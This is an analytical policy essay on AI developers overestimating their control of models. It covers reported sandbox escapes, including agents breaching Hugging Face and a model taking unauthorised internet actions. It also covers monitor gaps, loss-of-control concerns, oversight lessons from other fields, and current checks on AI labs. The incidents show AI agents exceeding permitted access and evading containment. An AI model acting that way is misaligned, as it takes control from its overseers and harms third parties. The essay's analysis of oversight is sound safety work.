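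A low rate per run can also add up to a high risk for the company. If nothing had changed, another 141,000 runs at 1 in 35,000 would have had about a 98% chance of producing at least one more incident. The rate doesn't measure how much harm an incident does, and it describes models that will soon be out of date.

The figure also doesn't set an upper bound, because the search may have missed incidents. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but it shows little about how well the search would find an unfamiliar kind, because Anthropic already knew about those four. Even if the count were complete, the true rate could be higher than the observed one, because a true rate of about 1 in 15,000 would produce four or fewer incidents in such a sample roughly one time in twenty. That calculation treats the incidents as independent, but all four happened in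 tests built by the same firm, which makes the true rate even more uncertain.

Some incidents fall outside the count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was meant to have internet access. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

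### Neglected security or outmatched security

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, blames ordinary security practice. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed, because it kept a connection to another service. She used to audit high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet. If she is right, OpenAI could have had much more control than it did. Anthropic's incidents fit the same explanation, since the company accepts that checking every internet connection before the tests would have helped.

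Others think good practice won't solve the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asks what to expect from much more powerful models if one at this level can't be contained. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wants people to prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

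Events after OpenAI improved its security give some support to each side. In August, OpenAI described new layers of protection for its research environment. A month later, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, which is the kind of mistake Khlaaf has in mind. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes drills that OpenAI ran before restarting, in which its agents still found ways through the strengthened barriers. That result supports Hobbhahn and Wildeford, although the drills were meant to find such flaws.

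The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different mistakes. If Khlaaf is right, OpenAI trusted measures that it could have checked against the practice of older industries such as nuclear power. If Hobbhahn is right, even a developer that passes such a check may overestimate its control, because nobody yet knows what a more capable model will be able to do.

Neither explanation accounts for the restart on 7 July, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had breached an internal system.

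### The UN panel's position

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up to assess AI, discussed this incident in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026). The panel treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. It adds that more capable systems may be better at finding loopholes and concealing what they do.

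The panel also notes that stopping the agents this time does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. This objection is stronger than the one about the shuttle's safe flights. The 3/n rule applies only when the risk is constant, and NASA flew much the same shuttle each time, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. A year of successful containment is therefore evidence mainly about that year's models.

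By the same reasoning, pessimists can't conclude that a later escape will be unstoppable just because agents escaped once before people stopped them. The panel declines to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. That seems right, because a single well-documented incident can show that something is possible but not how likely it is.

The panel makes no recommendations, but it points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Anthropic's experience supports that point, since the company searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

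### What OpenAI now claims

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a new account of its safeguards. The table compares the account's main claims, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), with how the company worked before the July incident.

| | Before July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection during tests | An isolated environment | Isolation, network barriers and monitoring |
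| Monitoring of research models | Not by default during evaluations | All activity by the most capable models |
| If a model reaches the internet | Staff decide whether to stop the test | The work pauses automatically and staff get an alert |

OpenAI also now accepts that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it does not claim that the new environments are impossible to breach. It plans for its barriers to fail, which probably gives it more control than it had when it was more confident.

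The September lapse is the best evidence for the new system. A barrier failed, the monitors detected it, and OpenAI halted training. This test was not staged, and the company passed the part it had failed in June. But it is one case, and the record would not include any escape the monitors missed.

OpenAI also claimed in August that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had expanded that monitoring after studying the incident, so a good result was to be expected. Staff had also received a warning from the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue.

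For the same reason, the speed of the new off switch matters less than it seems. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, but eight days passed between the June alarm and the decision to take the breached system offline. The automatic pause is the more important improvement because it takes effect without anyone having to be convinced.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its own new monitors and published less favourable results. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that most worried the company. A developer that starts relying on monitors instead of barriers can overestimate the monitors too, especially if whatever gets past one layer can also get past the next.

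Most of the evidence for OpenAI's claims still comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what outside researchers found in six days at the company. They studied how the agents had behaved, not whether the new barriers would hold. OpenAI did not announce the first phase of a programme for outsiders to assess its safeguards and monitoring until 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star".

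### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced those assessments. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and one of "80 known incidents". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he also called it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

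These are allegations, and a court may reject them. The figure of 80 depends on what counts as an incident. If it is roughly right, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's talk of a rare confluence of events. OpenAI's reply that the problem is known across the industry doesn't help the company much here, since a known problem is easier to foresee.

If OpenAI's leaders should have expected an escape but did not, they may have been overconfident. But California also accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. If its leaders knew the danger and continued, they judged their control accurately and took the risk anyway, which is a different and more serious charge.

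Internal messages from May to July could help settle which it was. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked it to preserve its documents. If those records become public, they may show what staff and leaders expected before knowing how the tests would end.

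## Which checks have reduced overconfidence in other fields

In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, reviewed the alarms and decided whether to continue. Other fields have long had people judging risks while having a stake in the answer. Researchers have tested some remedies, and the strongest evidence is about who pays the person doing the checking.

### Who pays the checker

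Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this worked badly. Factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up figures. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

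The researchers then ran a two-year trial with the state regulator at 473 plants. They chose roughly half of the plants at random, assigned their auditors by lot, and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made surprise visits to re-check a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their figures matched the re-checks, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

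False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so an honest report could now get those plants punished severely. Honest auditing would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on the reports.

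The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when somebody re-checks the figures. If nobody re-checks them, a factory can pay its assigned auditor on the side. About 30% of the plants under the new system escaped the check in a given year by filing no audit, usually on the grounds that the rules did not apply to them.

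The Gujarat trial dealt with dishonesty more than overconfidence. Regulators, auditors and factories already agreed before it began that the audits were unreliable, so the audits probably fooled few people. But unreliable reports can badly mislead leaders who trust them, and the Gujarat auditors wrote much better reports when the factories no longer chose or paid them. NASA had a similar aim when it paid its technical authority's engineers from a central fund.

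### Independent directors and confident chief executives

Oversight by a company's board can also act as a check. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required listed companies to have an independent audit committee. New stock exchange rules also required most of these companies' directors to be independent. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) tested whether these changes restrained overconfident chief executives, using data on American companies from 1992 to 2012. Like the study by Hirshleifer's team, it treated holding on to profitable stock options as a sign of confidence.

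Before the act, companies with more confident chief executives invested more than others in their industry. Afterwards, about three-quarters of that difference disappeared. The companies also took less risk, and their profits and market value improved. These changes did not occur at companies with confident chief executives that had already met the act's requirements, so the end of the dot-com boom is a less likely explanation. However, companies that had adopted independent boards early may have differed in other ways.

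The chief executives may not have changed their minds. Their measured confidence stayed fairly stable over the years, as one would expect if directors were blocking projects that the executives still believed in.

Researchers writing for the Wisconsin School of Business found that overconfident chief executives kept managing their reported earnings after the act, for example by adjusting accounts and discretionary spending. They argue that at least some of the improvement in performance came from steps that did not build long-term value. This criticism weakens the finding about profits more than the one about investment. It also shows how executives can satisfy their overseers by improving the numbers those overseers check.

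Lawsuits may restrain executives as well. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues report in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that overconfident executives were more likely to face shareholder suits and appeared to behave more moderately after one. But moderation after a lawsuit would come too late if the company had already caused harm it couldn't undo.

### Having to explain a decision

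A much milder check leaves the decision with the same person but makes them explain it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the extensive research on this and found that having to explain a decision helps only under narrow conditions. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and if that audience cares about accuracy and how they reached their answer, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

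Each condition prevents an easier way of preparing for questions. People who have already decided can collect arguments for their decision, and people who know the audience's views can agree with those views. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

Experienced professionals react in these ways too. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Making them accountable could lead them to emphasise information their colleagues or clients would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate.

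It also matters whether people are judged on their results or their reasoning. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, consider this choice for intelligence agencies and find problems with both options. People judged on results may defend a failing decision even harder, or manipulate the measure. At the food company Heinz, division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose every year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to keep the growth steady. Judging people on their reasoning avoids punishing bad luck, but analysts may then put their effort into looking rigorous.

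Pressure can also replace one kind of error with another. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are building nuclear weapons. One who dreads missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms, and one who dreads false alarms will miss more programmes, though neither has become better at telling the countries apart. A safety team that raises more alarms after a scandal may likewise have become less willing to be blamed for missing a danger without getting better at detecting one.

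### Stops fixed in advance

In large clinical trials, an independent monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is running, usually without the doctors or the sponsor seeing them. The best-known example of the board's value is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Heart attacks can leave survivors with extra heartbeats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. As *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains, the trial compared three such drugs with a placebo.

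In 1989 the board's review led to two of the drugs being stopped early. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Doctors had first confirmed that a drug suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, so the treatment was working by the only measure they could see. Bias in the evidence may also have contributed to their confidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that industry money had heavily distorted research on these drugs.

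A board still needs a threshold, and a strict one can let harm continue. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* trial, which tested a way of ventilating patients with severe lung failure, scheduled reviews after about a third and two-thirds of the expected deaths. The board would call the treatment harmful only if chance alone would produce the observed excess of deaths less than 1% of the time, and otherwise the investigators would not learn the results. The trial ran to its planned end, and 55.3% of the treated patients died within 28 days, compared with 49.3% of the others. A looser threshold might have saved some of the treated patients, but it would also stop more trials of useful treatments because of early deaths that were due to chance.

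A numerical rule can't settle every case either. In *Arrhythmia monitoring and outcome after myocardial infarction (BIO|GUARD-MI)*, a trial of implanted heart monitors, the board noticed more adverse events among patients with a monitor. It suspected that doctors, who knew which patients had monitors, were reporting those patients' problems more often. Although the trial had not met its formal criterion for stopping, the board raised the matter, and the sponsor brought in outside experts to judge.

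Boards often only advise sponsors. For instance, in the drug trial described in *Inhibition of the KCa2 potassium channel in atrial fibrillation*, the committee recommended dose changes, and the sponsor itself later ended the trial because too few patients had enrolled. Sponsors take the advice seriously because they would have to answer to regulators and ethics committees if they ignored a warning about deaths.

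#### Trading halts

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that people write the rule while they are calm so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. The 7% rule took effect four times in March 2020.

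China tried a similar rule in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. Once prices neared the first level, investors had a reason to sell before the market shut. The market reached both levels on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. People who see a stop coming may rush to act before it arrives, and a narrow gap between warning and closure makes this worse. The benefit of the American halts is harder to judge because nobody could observe the same crash without them.

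#### A stop and a reminder compared

Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Many plan to cut their losses but can't bring themselves to sell. *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2016) tested two remedies on 72 participants, who traded six imaginary assets over about 30 rounds. In each round a price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, which participants didn't know, so a fall in price was evidence of a poor asset.

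One group simply traded. A second could set prices at which the computer would sell automatically. A third set prices the same way, but the computer only sent a message when an asset reached one, and the participant decided whether to sell. The table shows how often people sold when they had the chance.

| Group | Sold at a loss, when possible | Sold at a gain, when possible |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5.9% | 14.1% |
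| Automatic sale | 25.2% | 14.6% |
| Reminder only | 5.0% | 13.8% |

Automatic selling made people about four times as likely to sell at a loss, while the reminder made no detectable difference. Participants could still change their limits in any round or buy an asset back right after the computer sold it, so it seems to have been enough that they had to act to keep a losing asset.

Of the 22 people analysed in the automatic group, 7 did not use the remedy and set no limits. Some may have had perfect self-control, and others may have overestimated theirs. A voluntary stop therefore tends to miss the people who most underestimate their need for it.

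The experiment has other limitations. The participants were students who earned about 17 euros each, and the researchers ran the reminder group in a separate session, though with the same price movements. The experiment also studied people's failure to carry out a plan, not their misjudgment of how much control they had. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that being able to commit to a sale shouldn't change what anyone believes about an asset. Still, this is the most direct comparison available between reminding people of a plan and carrying it out for them. A company that promises to pause has the same choice.

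### A research pause that held

Scientists have also stopped work voluntarily, without an automatic rule. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg later recalled that everyone had observed the pause, despite much grumbling.

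The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They left the most dangerous experiments on hold.

Several circumstances made this easier than a pause in a competitive industry would be:

- Few laboratories had mastered the technique, so its users largely knew one another.
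- The pause covered a short list of experiments, and scientists could get on with other work.
- The letter proposed a meeting early the next year, so researchers could expect a decision soon.
- Most of them depended on public grants, which gave government funders a way to enforce any rules that followed.
- Little money was at stake. Genentech, the company that first built a large business on the technique, did not exist until 1976.

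Berg himself wrote in 2008 that scientists would find such an agreement harder to reach now that so many work for companies.

The fears of 1974 proved largely exaggerated, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. The episode is weak evidence that scientists judged the danger accurately, but better evidence that a whole field can stop before anyone has proved harm, at least for a few months when it loses little by stopping. It is also a single case, and it became famous partly because it worked.

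### Checks on the estimate itself

The remaining methods are meant to make the judgement more accurate. Reference class forecasting bases an estimate on figures from similar completed projects instead of the details of the current one (the "inside view"). If past tram lines typically cost 40% more than planned, the planner adds 40% to the budget, and more to further reduce the risk of exceeding it.

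Edinburgh's tram line shows that forecasting from similar projects can improve a cost estimate and still leave it far too low. In 2004 the line's promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and added 25% for surprises, which brought it to about £320 million. Consultants who looked at similar projects concluded that the city needed 57% more than the base, or about £400 million, to be 80% sure of staying within budget. The line eventually cost £776 million, nearly twice the consultants' figure, even though it was shorter than planned. Because some projects overrun by far more than most, a single figure such as the 80% estimate can give planners false comfort.

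Randomised evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues gave some volunteers less than an hour of training, which included looking for comparable past cases. In every year, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained. The training covered other skills too, so the gain may not come only from looking for comparable cases. The questions were also about events that would soon have a clear answer, such as elections. A forecaster can't look up comparable cases of something that has never happened.

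#### Imagining failure and considering the opposite

In a premortem, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. But nobody knew how good the plan was, so the result shows that premortems lower people's confidence, not that they make it more accurate. A premortem would make confidence less accurate in someone who was already underconfident.

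Considering the opposite has been better tested. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. Students normally find more fault with the study that contradicts their view. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not reduce this bias. It disappeared when the researchers told them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result.

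Asking people to consider other outcomes works as a specific question, but asking for too many can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there weren't many.

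#### Assigned and sincere dissent

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissenters led others to think more widely and originally, while a devil's advocate could prompt people to come up with more arguments for their existing view. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that a devil's advocate reduced a group's preference for information that supported its decision, but that real disagreement reduced it more.

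Sincere dissent is harder to arrange than a devil's advocate, because a manager has to include people who already disagree and make it safe for them to say so. Even then the group may not listen, as when engineers warned NASA before the Challenger launch and lost the argument.

### Changing the judgement or removing the decision

Reference class forecasting, premortems, considering the opposite, dissent and accountability are meant to change what the decision maker believes. Automatic sales and trading halts take the decision away from that person at the moment it matters, and monitoring boards take away much of it. The Sarbanes-Oxley changes are closer to this second group, because chief executives seem to have stayed confident while investing less. In Gujarat, factories could no longer choose who reported on them, although the regulator still decided whom to punish.

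The evidence favours checks that take part of the decision away from the people being checked over those that try to change their beliefs. The best evidence for the first kind is a randomised trial in real factories, which found an effect on pollution as well as paperwork. The evidence for the second kind comes mostly from short experiments that measured opinions. Even a better estimate may not change what people do, as when Kahneman's textbook team carried on despite its own expert's accurate forecast. In the trading experiment, reminding people of their own plan also had no effect. However, researchers have rarely tested both kinds of check in the same way, so the difference in results may partly reflect where they tried them.

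Removing discretion also has a cost, because a rule will sometimes stop work for no good reason when a sensible person would have seen that the alarm was false. Suppose an alarm goes off and the chance of real danger is q. Carrying on through a real danger does net harm L, and a needless stop costs D. A person left to decide would carry on through a share m of real dangers and a share a of false alarms. An automatic stop does better when

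q × m × L > (1 − q) × a × D

Suppose q is 10%, L is 100 and D is 4. If the person would proceed despite half of the real dangers and three-quarters of the false alarms, the left side is 5 and the right side is 2.7, so the automatic stop is better. If the person would miss only a fifth of the real dangers, the left side falls to 2, and leaving the decision to the person is better. Overconfidence raises m, the share of real dangers the person would miss, which strengthens the case for an automatic stop, but the people who need to accept this argument are the least likely to think their own m is high.

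An automatic stop still depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the threshold. China's regulators made the stop automatic but set the thresholds badly. Checks on the estimate are most useful while the threshold is being chosen, when people can study similar cases and hear objections without a half-finished project to defend.

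## Which checks now apply to AI developers

Few checks on AI developers take part of a decision away from the developer, as the best-supported checks in other fields do. As of December 2026, outsiders can examine a developer's models and publish criticism, but in most cases the developer can proceed anyway. The table lists the main checks, including proposed ones, and the links of a conditional plan that each covers.

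| Check | Links covered | Who can overrule it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Noticing | Anthropic | Several in 2026 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Noticing | Anthropic | Six METR staff, announced in October |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Noticing | OpenAI | Agreements signed in November |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Decision, action | Anthropic | Announced on 30 November |
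| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Threshold, decision | Not settled | Proposal only |
| California's SB 53 | Decision | The developer, by rewriting its framework | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Threshold, noticing, decision | EU courts | In force, with gaps in incident reporting |
| Amodei's principles for legislation | All four | Not settled | Proposal only |

### Reviews that arrive after the decision

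Anthropic lets outside reviewers see material that it removes from its public risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. METR published a second version of that review and did the same in May for the report on automated research. Both times METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the reviews seem to have improved what the company told the public.

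They could not affect the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. The next review also came late. On 5 November, METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then the company had newer models. A reviewer who finds a serious mistake that late can only correct the record, because the company has already made its decision.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline.

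### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same.

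Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access matters. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the agents' attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't assess those procedures by testing the model alone. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

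Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero, Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

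Anthropic also states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture makes financial dependence harder to judge. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. With that much money tied to the partnership, Accenture would have a lot to lose by falling out with Anthropic. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. It also chose its own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did before the audit trial.

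OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

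Each assessor gets the access its project needs, which is less than Altman promised. An evaluator with an employee's access can follow up unexpected problems, while one with access only for a set project will mostly find the kinds of problems it was looking for. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the September pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

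Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This disclosure protects against some misunderstandings, but the public might never see a worried employee's full account.

### A wait before using new models

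Anthropic's newest check is a promise to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes models more capable, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety and security work is exempt, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

The wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, though Anthropic judges which ones do. Unlike a pause trigger, it doesn't require anyone to notice danger or argue for a halt. The company calls it an experiment and can end it at any time. Anthropic announced it only on 30 November, so it has no track record yet.

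Staff can keep using the previous model during the wait, which limits the slowdown in research. Suppose the old model makes research 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 3.3 times as fast. In 14 days, researchers using the old model do work that would take 42 days without AI, instead of 46.2. With the new model, they could make up the missing 4.2 days' worth in less than a day and a half. The loss recurs with each new model and delays the models that follow, so the total grows.

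In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) based their estimates on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland, using the project's own model, predicted a delay of about four weeks to AI that could do nearly all office work. The 37-day and four-week estimates are close partly because they come from the same forecasting project, so they don't independently confirm each other.

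Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The 37-day delay on offer is about a tenth of a year. Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop altogether, considers it so small that he can hardly find words for it. Lifland is more favourable and sees some value in practising a method that a government could later require for longer.

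### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

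The second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer, which NASA failed to do before the Challenger launch. Shared thresholds would also weaken the excuse that a rival has gone ahead without safeguards. However, neither principle specifies who decides what counts as "sufficient", and an evolving limit can rise whenever a developer approaches it. Downes concludes that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That seems too harsh for a first outline, but the principles would restrain a company only if someone else set the thresholds and judged the safeguards.

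OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is about as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words. Using one measure would make companies easier to compare. But further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss the increase in hacking ability.

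### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow a published safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer.

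A company can largely comply with California's framework rule by rewriting its framework. If the framework requires the company to halt training when a model reaches a certain score, ignoring that requirement would break the law. But the company could replace the requirement, continue training, and publish the new framework with a justification up to 30 days later. It would then have to follow the new framework, and it could not knowingly mislead the public about the danger. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

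The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also report on each of these models when they release it, and must normally have independent evaluators assess it.

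Companies that sign the code still choose how much risk to accept and may revise their frameworks, but they must explain the changes to the AI Office. They must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for persuasion, so the code can make a company examine a danger that its framework leaves out. Rewriting a framework therefore does less to reduce a company's obligations in Europe than in California.

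Under the AI Act, the Commission can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company if it refuses. This is the clearest power any outside body has to stop a developer, but it covers only sales in Europe, and a model can also cause harm during training or internal use.

The AI Office can act only on problems it knows about. The Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the scope of this duty is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software library service RubyGems. It has not disclosed whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, so a near miss may not count, although near misses gave NASA its best warnings.

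### Proposals for stronger laws

Amodei set out five principles for American legislation on 30 November. The first three would require developers to:

- assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents
- submit models to tests by the government or by organisations it licenses
- admit embedded evaluators

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The fourth principle would write a wait like Anthropic's into law. The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. The fifth principle would bar a developer from training or releasing a model above certain thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to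 match.

Together these would cover all four links and give the final decision to someone outside the company. Lifland supports the power to block but disputes the fifth principle. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements. A cap would be easier to check, though it would also slow harmless research.

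Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Congress has passed little AI legislation so far. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

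*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed by September, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. It does not call for a pause. The signatories write that the world lacks these tools, and that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They are mostly concerned with the fourth link, because one company's pause does little if rivals continue. One signatory warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

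### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control of AI one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They would have every developer answer three questions in public:

1. Which people in the company have the power to refuse, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
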